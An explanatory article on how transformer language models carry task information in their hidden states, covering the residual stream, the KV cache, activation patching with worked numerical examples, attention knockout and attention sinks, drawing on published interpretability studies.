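# Where task information sits in a transformer's hidden states just before it starts to answer

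## What happens inside a transformer before it produces its first token?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Given a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, or piece of text, and a chatbot produces a reply by repeating this computation for each token. Before the first token of the reply appears, the model has processed the whole prompt and computed many intermediate vectors, called hidden states. These vectors contain the information that determines the answer, such as the task, the facts and numbers in the question and, in a chatbot, whether to comply with a request or refuse it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to find out which vectors hold which information. Most of their experiments use short tasks and models with published weights and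 at most about 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems or to long prompts.

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives a short example prompt, "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a capable model continues with "Yellow". The prompt doesn't say that the task is to name each item's colour, so the model has to infer this from the two examples. Inferring a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

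### The grid of positions and layers

The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it processes. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and every model has its own way of dividing text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a browser tool for looking inside such models. If a tokeniser gives each word, arrow and comma of the corn prompt a token of its own, the prompt has ten positions:

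| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Apple | → | Red | , | Lime | → | Green | , | Corn | → |

Each token becomes a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes an updated vector, called a hidden state, for every position. The hidden states form a grid with positions along one side and layers along the other. In a model with 80 layers, the ten-token corn prompt produces 800 hidden states, not counting the ten starting vectors. The series of states at a single position is that position's residual stream.

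A layer has two components. The attention component consists of many attention heads, each of which copies a weighted mix of information from earlier positions to the current one, with weights that depend on how well vectors from the two positions match. The other component, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a small network that works on each position separately. Both add their output to the existing state instead of replacing it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the update is

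*h*(ℓ, *t*) = *h*(ℓ−1, *t*) + attention(ℓ, *t*) + MLP(ℓ, *t*)

where *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the hidden state at position *t* after layer ℓ. The MLP takes the sum of the first two terms as its input, so it works after attention within each layer. (The equation leaves out a rescaling of the state before each component.) Applying the update from the first layer to the last layer, *L*, gives

*h*(*L*, *t*) = *h*(0, *t*) + Σₖ [attention(*k*, *t*) + MLP(*k*, *t*)], for *k* = 1 to *L*.

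The final state at a position is therefore its starting vector plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added there. At position 10, the starting vector encodes only an arrow. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models add information about word order only during attention, so all three arrows in the prompt start from the same vector. MLPs cannot move information between positions, so anything about corn, colours or the two examples must reach the last arrow's state through attention.

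The causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The arrow at position 2 has access to "Apple" and itself, so its hidden states would be the same if the prompt continued with "Fruit" instead of "Red". "Corn", at position 9, can already draw on both examples, but only the last arrow, at position 10, can draw on the entire prompt. An attention head in layer ℓ uses the states that layer ℓ−1 produced, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). Moving information from one position to another therefore takes at least one layer. If "Red" picks up information about "Apple" in layer 5, the last arrow can get it from "Red" in layer 6 at the earliest.

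### The read-out from the last position

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by a matrix called the unembedding, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function then turns the scores into probabilities, which the software uses to pick the output token. For the first output token, only the final state of the last prompt token enters this calculation.

The model performs the same operation at every other position. At position 2 it predicts what follows "Apple →", but this prediction goes unused because "Red" already comes next in the prompt. Predictions at every position were among the things that confused thirteen philosophy graduate students at a workshop held by Lincroft and colleagues, since a chat window shows only the finished reply.

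The final states of positions 1 to 9 have no influence on the first output token, though their states in earlier layers may influence it a great deal. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that, at any layer, the hidden states of all positions together completely determine the probabilities of the next token. Halfway up an 80-layer model, the corn prompt has ten of these vectors, any of which might hold something indispensable. After the last layer, the vector at position 10 is enough by itself. Whatever determines "Yellow" must therefore reach position 10 no later than the last layer's attention step.

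The architecture does not determine what information reaches the last arrow, where it comes from, at which layer it arrives, or what form it takes. Hendel and colleagues proposed that the early layers at the last arrow infer the task from the examples, and that the later layers apply it to "Corn". But the model can also attend to the examples from the position of "Corn". The state there might hold "yellow" by the middle layers, and the last arrow might copy that answer near the end, in which case the last position would never hold the task. Or information about the task might build up at the earlier arrows and commas and move on from there. All of these routes put the answer at position 10, so only experiments can tell them apart.

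### The KV cache and the rest of the answer

Suppose the model has produced "Yellow" and the answer continues. "Yellow" becomes position 11, and the model computes a new residual stream for it. In every layer, the attention heads at position 11 need two vectors from each earlier position: a key, which helps set how strongly a head attends to that earlier position, and a value, which is the content the head copies. Recomputing these vectors for each new token would be slow, so the software keeps them in a store called the KV cache.

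Engineers therefore divide the work into two phases, which Li, Wang and Chen describe in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026). During prefill, the model processes the prompt and fills the cache. During decoding, it adds one token per step, and the new token's heads can use the stored keys and values of the whole prompt and the answer so far. A model built like Llama-3.1-70B stores keys and values for 8 heads in each of its 80 layers. Each key or value has 128 numbers at 2 bytes per number, so one token takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 320 KiB. The corn prompt takes up about 3 MiB.

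*PrefillShare* (2026) writes prefill as (*y*₁, *C*) = *F*(*X*, ∅), where one pass over the prompt *X*, starting from an empty cache, returns the first output token *y*₁ and the filled cache *C*. The model computes *y*₁ from the last prompt token's final state and caches that token's keys and values for later tokens to use. Loos and Eberle (2026) had to handle both roles of the last prompt token in *KV-Cache Patching*, where they made one model generate text from another model's cache. To include that token in the exchange, they ran both models on it, taking the cache entry from one and the output scores from the other.

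Everything must therefore pass through the last prompt position only for the first output token. Position 11 can attend to "Apple" and "Red" directly. In a longer answer, much of the relevant information may stay at its original positions in the prompt until a later token uses it. In *As X, Do Y*, Xu (2026) found signs of this in prompts that assign the model a persona, such as a doctor or an engineer. When Xu removed the persona's description from the prompt, inserting a single state at the last position could not make up for it. Xu attributes this to the later answer tokens, which draw on the description through attention.

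The cache contains no information beyond the hidden states, because fixed operations turn each hidden state into its keys and values. Qasim and colleagues had six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters generate 30 tokens with and without a cache, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and the text was identical. Altering the cache therefore changes the same information as altering the prompt's hidden states, but at a different stage of processing.

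Some recent models depart from this design. In Qwen3.5-4B, one of the three models that Loos and Eberle studied, 24 of the 32 attention layers use linear attention, which merges all past tokens into one state of fixed size. In those layers, a later token cannot look up "Red" separately from "Apple", so it makes less sense to ask which position the information comes from. Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, which appear in many of the experiments, use standard attention in every layer.

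### Three senses of "carrying" information

The claim that a hidden state carries the task may mean any of three things, each of which needs a different kind of test: that the task can be decoded from the state, that the state is enough to make the model perform the task in another context, or that the model's output depends on the state.

Decoding requires a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. For tasks like the one in the corn prompt, a researcher would run the model on many prompts that demonstrate different tasks and save the hidden state from the same cell of the grid each time. The researcher would then train the probe to predict the task from most of these states and test it on the rest. A linear probe computes *g*(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the hidden state, *W* and *b* are learned in training, and *g* converts the result into a prediction.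 If the probe does well on the unseen states, the task is decodable at that cell.

Barez and colleagues list several ways a good score can mislead. The probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A powerful probe can also find patterns in noise. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced a check that trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. A poor score is also inconclusive, since the information may be present in a form too complicated for the probe.

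Even if a probe correctly detects information in a state, the model may not use it. The layout of the grid guarantees that some information goes unused. For example, a probe can probably identify the colour task from the final-layer state at "Lime", but no later computation takes that state as input. Information can also fail to affect the answer at the read-out. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example with a label *Z* that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The last state equals *Z*, and the scores for the two possible answers are 0 and *Z* − 2. The second score is always lower, so the model always gives the first answer and is right half the time, although its state reveals the label exactly. Something similar happens in trained models. In one test from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final-layer state identified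 the correct value with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance, on only the trials where the model had given a wrong value.

Testing whether a state is sufficient for a task requires an intervention. In activation patching, the experimenter takes a state from a run on one prompt and inserts it into a run on another. If the model then performs the first prompt's task, the state was sufficient to produce the task in the new context, and the information is transferable. This test is harder to pass than decoding because the rest of the model must be able to use the inserted state. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, ran both tests on Google's Gemma 3 models. Their probes could distinguish 14 tasks using states from tokens throughout the prompt, but only certain tokens yielded states that reliably made the model do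 the task without the examples.

To test whether a model depends on something, the experimenter removes it and checks whether performance drops. The removal can be as narrow as one direction in the hidden state *h*. If *w* is the direction that a probe uses to detect a property, replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w* removes the component along *w* and leaves the rest unchanged. A drop in performance indicates that the model relied on that component, but the absence of a drop proves little because the model may have used another copy of the information, as Barez and colleagues point out.

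A state can be sufficient to produce a behavior without being necessary for it. Loos and Eberle trained Llama-3.1-8B to write out its reasoning even when told not to. The trained model's cache was enough to produce this behavior in the original model, but the trained model still behaved this way when it worked from the original model's cache. The original model already did this fairly often, so the example is not a clean one. A model's output can also depend on states that are hard to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image-processing transformers that count objects, patching certain middle-layer states changed the count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the objects' states, but patching those states had no effect.

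*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested whether attention heads carry a task instruction that can be moved from one prompt to another. Disabling five heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by 1.875, against at most 0.486 for other kinds of problem. Probes could read the type of problem from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's normal output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. When Quirke moved that head's output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, which looked like a successful transfer. But a control patch between two problems that called for the same operation raised the corresponding log-probability by even more, 1.338. The head had passed on something general about its prompt rather than an instruction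 to add. Quirke tested individual heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so a transferable instruction could still exist elsewhere in the hidden states, including in the full hidden state of the last prompt token.

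## How does activation patching locate information?

Quirke copied the output of one attention head at a time from one prompt to another. To find where information sits, researchers repeat this kind of replacement, usually once for each position at each layer, and map the effects. The map depends on what the model has learned, but also on the architecture, the pair of prompts and how the experimenter measures the output.

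### The procedure

A patching experiment starts from two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in", which should lead to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome". One serves as the clean prompt, whose answer the experimenter tries to restore, and the other as the corrupted prompt. The model then runs three times:

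1. The model processes the clean prompt, and the software saves its hidden states.
2. The model processes the corrupted prompt, and the experimenter records the scores of "Paris" and "Rome".
3. The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the software replaces the hidden state at one position after one layer with the saved state from the clean run. All later layers work from the altered state.

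If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome" in the third run, the inserted state contained information that distinguishes the two landmarks, in a form that later layers could use. In Lincroft and colleagues' browser tool, moving the layer-20 state at "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt changed the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". The experimenter then repeats step 3 for the next cell. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that the positions after the landmark line up.

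Any prompt sets off many computations at once, so the two prompts are chosen to differ in only one respect. The forum post *how to think about activation patching* explains that most computations then run the same way on both prompts, so replacing their results changes nothing, which excludes them from the comparison.

Experimenters often measure the output by the logit difference, which is the score of the clean answer minus the score of the corrupted one, before the model converts scores into probabilities. To compare results across prompts, they rescale it:

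effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Values below 0 or above 1 can also occur.

### A worked example

Suppose a model with four layers continues "Rome lies in" with "Italy" and "Paris lies in" with "France", and every word is one token. The numbers here are invented. The logit difference, "Italy" minus "France", is 3.0 for the clean Rome prompt and −2.0 for the corrupted Paris prompt, so the denominator is 5.0. If patching the first position after layer 2 gives a logit difference of 1.0, the effect is (1.0 + 2.0) / 5.0 = 0.6. The full grid might look like this, with the patched logit difference first and the effect in brackets:

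| State replaced | Position 1 (Rome/Paris) | Position 2 (lies) | Position 3 (in) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 3.0 (1.0) | −2.0 (0.0) | −2.0 (0.0) |
| After layer 1 | 2.5 (0.9) | −1.5 (0.1) | −2.0 (0.0) |
| After layer 2 | 1.0 (0.6) | −1.0 (0.2) | −1.5 (0.1) |
| After layer 3 | −1.5 (0.1) | −2.0 (0.0) | 2.0 (0.8) |
| After layer 4 | −2.0 (0.0) | −2.0 (0.0) | 3.0 (1.0) |

The architecture alone determines the top and bottom rows. The tokens "lies" and "in" have the same starting vectors in both prompts, so replacing them restores nothing. Replacing the starting vector of "Paris" with that of "Rome" turns the corrupted run into the clean run, so it must restore everything. In the bottom row, only position 3 feeds the read-out, so its effect is always 1 and that of the other two is always 0. Successfully patching the last position's final state therefore shows nothing about how the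 model solves the task.

Replacing all three states in any row at once would also give an effect of 1. But the effects of replacing single cells need not add up to 1, because later layers can respond differently to combined changes than to each change alone. In the row for layer 2, the single-cell effects add up to 0.9.

The middle rows of the map show that most of the effect is still at position 1 after layer 2 but is at position 3 after layer 3. The heads in layer 3 must therefore have copied most of what matters from the city's position to the last one. A little went through "lies", and layer 4 still reads a remainder from position 1. The map doesn't show what form the information took. Layer 3 may have written "Italy" to the last position, or it may have written "Rome", which layer 4 then converted into a country.

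Experiments on real models show similar shifts. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a Llama model solved problems that combined a weekday with a number. The number had reached the last position by layer 15. Patching the weekday at its own position stopped working after layers 15 to 17, and the answer appeared at the last position from about layer 18. The shift was more gradual in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026). Averaged over 160 prompt pairs, the effect was concentrated on the question's keywords in layers 12 to 26 and on the last token in layers 20 to 35. Researchers can pick out a single layer by finding the largest rise at the last position. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), the average recovery there jumped from 0.09 to 0.55 at layer 20.

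Patching can have an effect near 0 even when the model uses the information. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions to avoid a particular word. Replacing one position's state with the state from a run without the instruction changed the word's probability by less than 0.01 in layers 0 to 17, because later layers could still read the instruction at other positions. At layer 27, in cases where the model had followed the instruction, the same replacement raised the word's probability by 0.38.

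### Restoring the answer or breaking it

The experimenter can also insert corrupted states into the clean run and see which ones break the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising, and it tests whether the clean state is necessary to maintain the behaviour. They call inserting clean states into the corrupted run denoising, which tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

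The two directions can give opposite results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine components A and B that both feed into an output:

| How the output depends on A and B | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Corrupt only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
| Either is enough | The answer returns | No effect, because B still works |

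Denoising would miss A in the first row, and noising would miss it in the second. Denoising can also make a late component look like the whole mechanism. In another of their invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean output brings back the answer, because that output already reflects the information the head supplied in the clean run. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words.

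A theorem in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives another, mathematical reason why a component can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. The effect of patching a component depends on the difference between its values on the two prompts, while the effect of removing it depends on its value on the prompt under test. Neither quantity limits the other without further assumptions. A component encoding that the answer is a country would have the same value for Rome and Paris, so patching it would do nothing, although removing it might ruin both answers.

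### Heads, MLPs and paths

Patching a hidden state replaces everything that has accumulated at a position up to that layer. To find which component contributed the information, researchers patch the output of a single attention head or MLP and leave the rest of the state unchanged. The effects are often small. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, patching in a single head's clean output had almost no effect when the rest of the state was corrupted, so the experimenters also restored the previous layer's state and used that restoration alone as the baseline.

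Researchers can also patch several adjacent layers together. Zhang and Nanda did this with MLPs in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, using windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. The highest effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the individual layers' effects, respectively. A peak in such a map reflects the effect of the whole window, and no single layer in it need be important by itself.

Another limitation of ordinary patching is that a changed head affects every later component that reads its output. Path patching restricts the change to chosen connections. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the technique in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to study how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should add "Mary". The researchers replaced each head's output at the last position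 with its output for a sentence with three unrelated names, but let the change reach the final scores only directly or through MLPs, not through other heads. Three heads clearly lowered the logit difference between the two names when patched. These heads, which the researchers called Name Movers, attend to earlier names and copy them to the output. The researchers then patched the paths into the Name Movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, and found four heads that steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name, "John". Working backwards in this way, they identified 26 heads in all.

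In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) applied path patching to a larger model, Gemma-2 9B. Their prompts contained sums that were all off by one, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", so the expected answer to "3+3=" was 7. They replaced an attention head's output with its output for ordinary sums and let the change spread as far as a chosen target. Then they inserted the target's new value into an otherwise unchanged run. Six heads seemed to pass on the extra 1. When they replaced the outputs of all six at once, accuracy on the off-by-one sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model went back to ordinary addition. Replacing the outputs of six randomly chosen heads made little difference, so the drop was not caused merely by disturbing that many heads.

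Ablation removes a component's contribution without taking a value from one particular second prompt. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero, but later components may rely on its usual average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this version, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant. Every sentence in their task repeats a name, and averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, so they averaged over sentences with three different names.

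### Attention knockout

A patching map shows where a state matters, and the route the information took has to be inferred from the shift between positions. Attention knockout tests a route directly. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". To stop position *r* from attending to position *c* in a layer, they set the corresponding entry of the attention mask to minus infinity in every head:

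*M*(*r*, *c*) = −∞

The function that converts match scores into attention weights then gives position *c* a weight of exactly 0. In the Rome example, an experimenter could block position 3 from attending to position 1 in layer 3. If this made the answer "Italy" less likely, it would confirm the route inferred from the map.

Geva and colleagues blocked the same connection in several neighbouring layers at once, 9 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and 5 of 28 in GPT-J. With fewer layers blocked, an attention head in a nearby layer might copy the same information. Preventing the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) blocked six neighbouring layers, also about a fifth of the model.

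A knockout blocks only the direct route between two positions, so information can still travel through a third. It also makes the head copy more than usual from the remaining positions, because a head's attention weights always add up to 1 and the blocked position's share goes to the others. Blocking other connections of the same kind helps rule out general disruption as the cause of any change in the output.

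*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) made such comparisons in a 28-layer model that chooses among answer options. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token from which the model computes the option's score. When the researchers attached the names to the wrong descriptions, their further-trained version of the model still picked the option with the correct name on 66.9% of 320 questions. Preventing each marker from attending to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2% and left accuracy on the original questions at 90%. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options had no effect. Likewise, patching in the markers' original states undid the swap from layer 16 onwards, whereas patching in those of the descriptions, question and text did not. As a check on their code, the researchers also patched a layer with its own states and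 confirmed that the output didn't change. The model is an encoder, in which tokens can also attend to later tokens, so the result supports the method more than any conclusion about chatbots.

### How the corrupted prompt changes the map

Patching can find only information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates information about the landmark, while pairing it with the same phrase in Italian locates information about the language. In multiple-choice questions, the two prompts can differ in either the letter of the correct option or its content. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) used both kinds of pair.

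Even small differences in how the prompt is altered can affect which heads patching detects. Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" in sentences like the one about Mary and John, then patched each head in turn. Measuring by logit difference, they detected only one of the three Name Movers. When they instead changed the two names in the first clause, they found all three with nearly every variant of the method. The Name Movers copy a name from the first clause, so they transmit changes to those names.

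The corruption can also be random noise added to the starting vectors of the key tokens, so the experimenter doesn't need a matching prompt. Researchers used this version, often called causal tracing, in early work on where models store facts. Zhang and Nanda compared it with swapping in a similar name, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, patching the MLPs at the subject's last token produced a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped names, the peak was one-fifth to one-half as high and hardly stood out.

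Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a condition that did not occur in training. On normal sentences, the Name Mover heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, but under noise the heads split their attention between the correct name (0.26) and the other one (0.21). Restoring the heads that steer the Name Movers gave a normalised effect of 1.04 after a swap and only 0.49 after noise. They call this evidence tentative, and in some arithmetic tasks the swap produced the sharper peak. They still recommend swapping tokens wherever possible.

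### How the metric changes the map

Many experiments measure the probability of the correct answer instead of the logit difference. The same change in a token's logit can change its probability by very different amounts. If a patch adds 2 to the logit of a token whose probability is 50%, the probability rises to about 88%. If the token starts at 0.1%, the same addition raises it to only about 0.7%. Even if several components contribute equally to the logit, a map of probabilities will show the largest effect for whichever one acts where the probability changes fastest. Accuracy is a cruder measure still, because it changes only when the top answer does.

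The choice of metric can change which position seems to matter most. Zhang and Nanda compared the summed MLP effects at a subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. With swapped names, the last token's total was 4.33 times as large by probability but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total by logit difference.

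Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In the corrupted runs with swapped names, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so it had almost no room to fall. Measuring probability therefore missed one head that suppresses the correct name, while measuring the logit difference revealed it.

Zhang and Nanda, like Heimersheim and Nanda, prefer the logit difference, but it too has a weakness: a patch can raise it just by lowering the wrong answer's score. Suppose a patch in the Rome example disrupts the model so badly that "Italy" and "France" receive equal scores. The logit difference becomes 0, and the effect is (0 + 2.0) / 5.0 = 0.4, although the patch brought in no information about Rome. Checking the two scores separately exposes the problem. Normalisation can also magnify noise when the clean and corrupted results are close together,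 because it divides by the small gap between them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studied how models count letters, similarly rejected one relative measure because it reacted too strongly to small score changes where the model had already suppressed the correct token.

### Combining patches

Recent papers advise treating a single patch as one piece of evidence among several. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of refusal. If replacing a state makes a model refuse a request, the experiment supports the claim that this intervention causes refusal on the tested prompts. It doesn't show that the state is the only source of refusal, or that the effect would extend to new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with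 ablation, path patching, fresh prompts and control patches of unrelated states.

Even a full sweep of the grid leaves something untested if it changes only one component at a time. Suppose patching head B lowers the logit difference by 0.5. It might lower it by more, or not at all, once an earlier head A has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose measuring this with four runs:

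*T* = *Y*(*u*, *v*) − *Y*(*u*, 0) − *Y*(0, *v*) + *Y*(0, 0)

Here *Y* is the logit difference, *u* and *v* are replacement outputs for heads A and B, and 0 means the experimenter holds a head at its original output. If the four results, in the order of the formula, are 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, then *T* is 0, and B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. If changing both heads gives 0.5 instead of 1.5, *T* is −1.0, and the effect measured for B alone no longer holds when A has also changed. Ordinary patching of A doesn't measure *Y*(*u*, 0), because B recomputes its output when A changes.

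Kadu and colleagues tried this on the Name Movers of GPT-2 small and the heads that steer them. In a typical run, *T* averaged 2.62% of the Name Mover's usual effect, although the largest value within a run was typically 17.4%. When they repeated the test on 24 new prompts, *T* stayed within both limits they had set in advance. The effects of these heads' outputs were therefore close to additive. The comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their values were too close to numerical error. Researchers would have to run the joint patches for other pairs of components, and for larger models, before assuming that separately measured effects add up.

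## What do attention weights show, and what do they leave out?

Patching and knockout take at least one extra run for every position or route tested. Attention weights require almost no extra computation, because the model already computes them whenever it processes a prompt. In the ten-token corn prompt, each head has ten weights at the last arrow, and they add up to 1. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it computes 1,440 weights for that position alone. A weight is only one of the factors that determine what a head adds to the hidden state, though researchers often display the weights as a heat map over the prompt and take the brightest tokens to be the ones the answer depends on.

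### From weights to a head's output

Let *q*(*t*) be a head's query at the current position *t*, and let *k*(*j*) and *v*(*j*) be its key and value for each position *j* up to *t*. The head scores how well each key matches the query and turns the scores into weights:

score(*t*, *j*) = *q*(*t*) · *k*(*j*) / √*d*

*α*(*t*, *j*) = exp(score(*t*, *j*)) / Σᵢ exp(score(*t*, *i*)), for *i* = 1 to *t*

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key. The head adds up the values in proportion to their weights and multiplies the sum by an output matrix, *W*, which converts it to the length of the hidden state:

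head(*t*) = [Σⱼ *α*(*t*, *j*) *v*(*j*)] *W*

The result would be the same if the head multiplied each value by the output matrix before adding them up, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out:

head(*t*) = Σⱼ *α*(*t*, *j*) *f*(*j*), where *f*(*j*) = *v*(*j*) *W*

In this form, each position contributes a weight times a vector. A heat map shows the weight but not the vector's length or direction.

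This example uses invented numbers and hidden states with only two entries. Suppose a head at the last arrow of the corn prompt has attention scores of 2.08 for "Apple" and 0 for both "Green" and "Corn". Its scores for the other positions are so low that their weights are practically 0. Since exp(2.08) is about 8 and exp(0) is 1, the three weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose also that the read-out adds the first entry of the state to the score of "Yellow" and ignores the second.

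| Position | Weight | *f*(*j*) | Weight × *f*(*j*) | Length of the product | Added to the score of "Yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.48, 0.64) | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Green | 0.1 | (0, 12) | (0, 1.2) | 1.2 | 0 |
| Corn | 0.1 | (8, 6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | 0.80 |

"Apple" has eight times the attention weight of "Corn", but its contribution is shorter and affects the answer less. "Green" makes the longest contribution, but it has no effect on "Yellow" because it points in a direction that the read-out does not use. A later layer could still use it. The value vectors alone would not show how much each word contributes either, because the output matrix can shrink a long value vector to almost nothing.

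The outputs of all heads in a layer add up, so one head can cancel another. If a second head adds (−1.28, 0) at the last arrow, it cancels the first head's entire effect on "Yellow" without changing the first head's weights. Zhang and Nanda measured the logit difference in GPT-2 small and found the head that suppresses the correct name, which counteracts the Name Movers in this way.

The labels on a heat map can mislead too. From the second layer on, a head reads states that already mix in information from other tokens. A large weight on the arrow at position 6 might bring over something about "Apple → Red", and a large weight on "Corn" might bring over "yellow". *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for studying attention heads, describes a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that tends to link places that do not belong together. In a text about a trip to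 Zambia, this head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The tokens alone don't reveal the connection, which is that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, while the median for the 51 other African countries they tried was 0.27.

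### Attention sinks

Many heads give their largest weight to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Xiao and colleagues called such a position an attention sink in 2023. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the first token sometimes receives 20 to 50% of all attention, even when it is a meaningless start marker. The share differs between heads. *Surgery* (2026) reports a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. The paper defines a sink by how much attention a token receives, not by its position, so later tokens can also be sinks.

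One cause is that a head's weights must add up to 1. A head that attends to names must still put its weight somewhere when the text contains none. If it puts most of its weight on a token with a very short *f*(*j*), it adds almost nothing to the hidden state. The first token suits this role because every text has one.

The causal mask also favours the first position. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that every later position can attend to the first token, which receives no information from any other token. Many models begin every prompt with the same start marker. The hidden states at that marker are then identical for all prompts, so they cannot contain the task or the question, and patching them from one prompt into another changes nothing. A bright start marker on an attention heat map therefore doesn't show where the task information sits.

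*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention sinks are useful because they prevent over-mixing. Each attention step blends information from several positions, and after many layers the states of different tokens could become too similar to tell apart. Putting weight on the sink leaves less for the other tokens, which slows the blending.

Other work examines how a model produces a sink. *BOS Summary* (2026) lists, among other findings, extremely large values in a few entries of the hidden state and a role for the rescaling of states. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) finds that the strong attention to the first token in GPT-2's first layer comes from LayerNorm, the rescaling step before attention. The paper splits the formula for the attention score into terms for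 the token, its position and combinations of the two, then examines the model's learned matrices without running any prompts. These findings concern how a sink arises, so they are compatible with the idea that sinks serve the model by letting heads switch off or limit mixing.

*BOS Summary* also cites an analysis of models that process both images and text, which found structured, global information in sinks that influences the model's output. In these models, some sinks lie on image patches later in the sequence, and the causal mask lets those positions collect information from earlier ones. A researcher looking for the task can therefore disregard a fixed start marker, but has to test a sink at any later position.

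### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about attention heat maps before most of this work on sinks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank the words much as other measures of importance do, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both conditions on small networks for tasks such as judging film reviews, recognising diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions. In most of these networks, a recurrent component (a BiLSTM) reads the text in both directions and produces one state per word. A single attention step averages the states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

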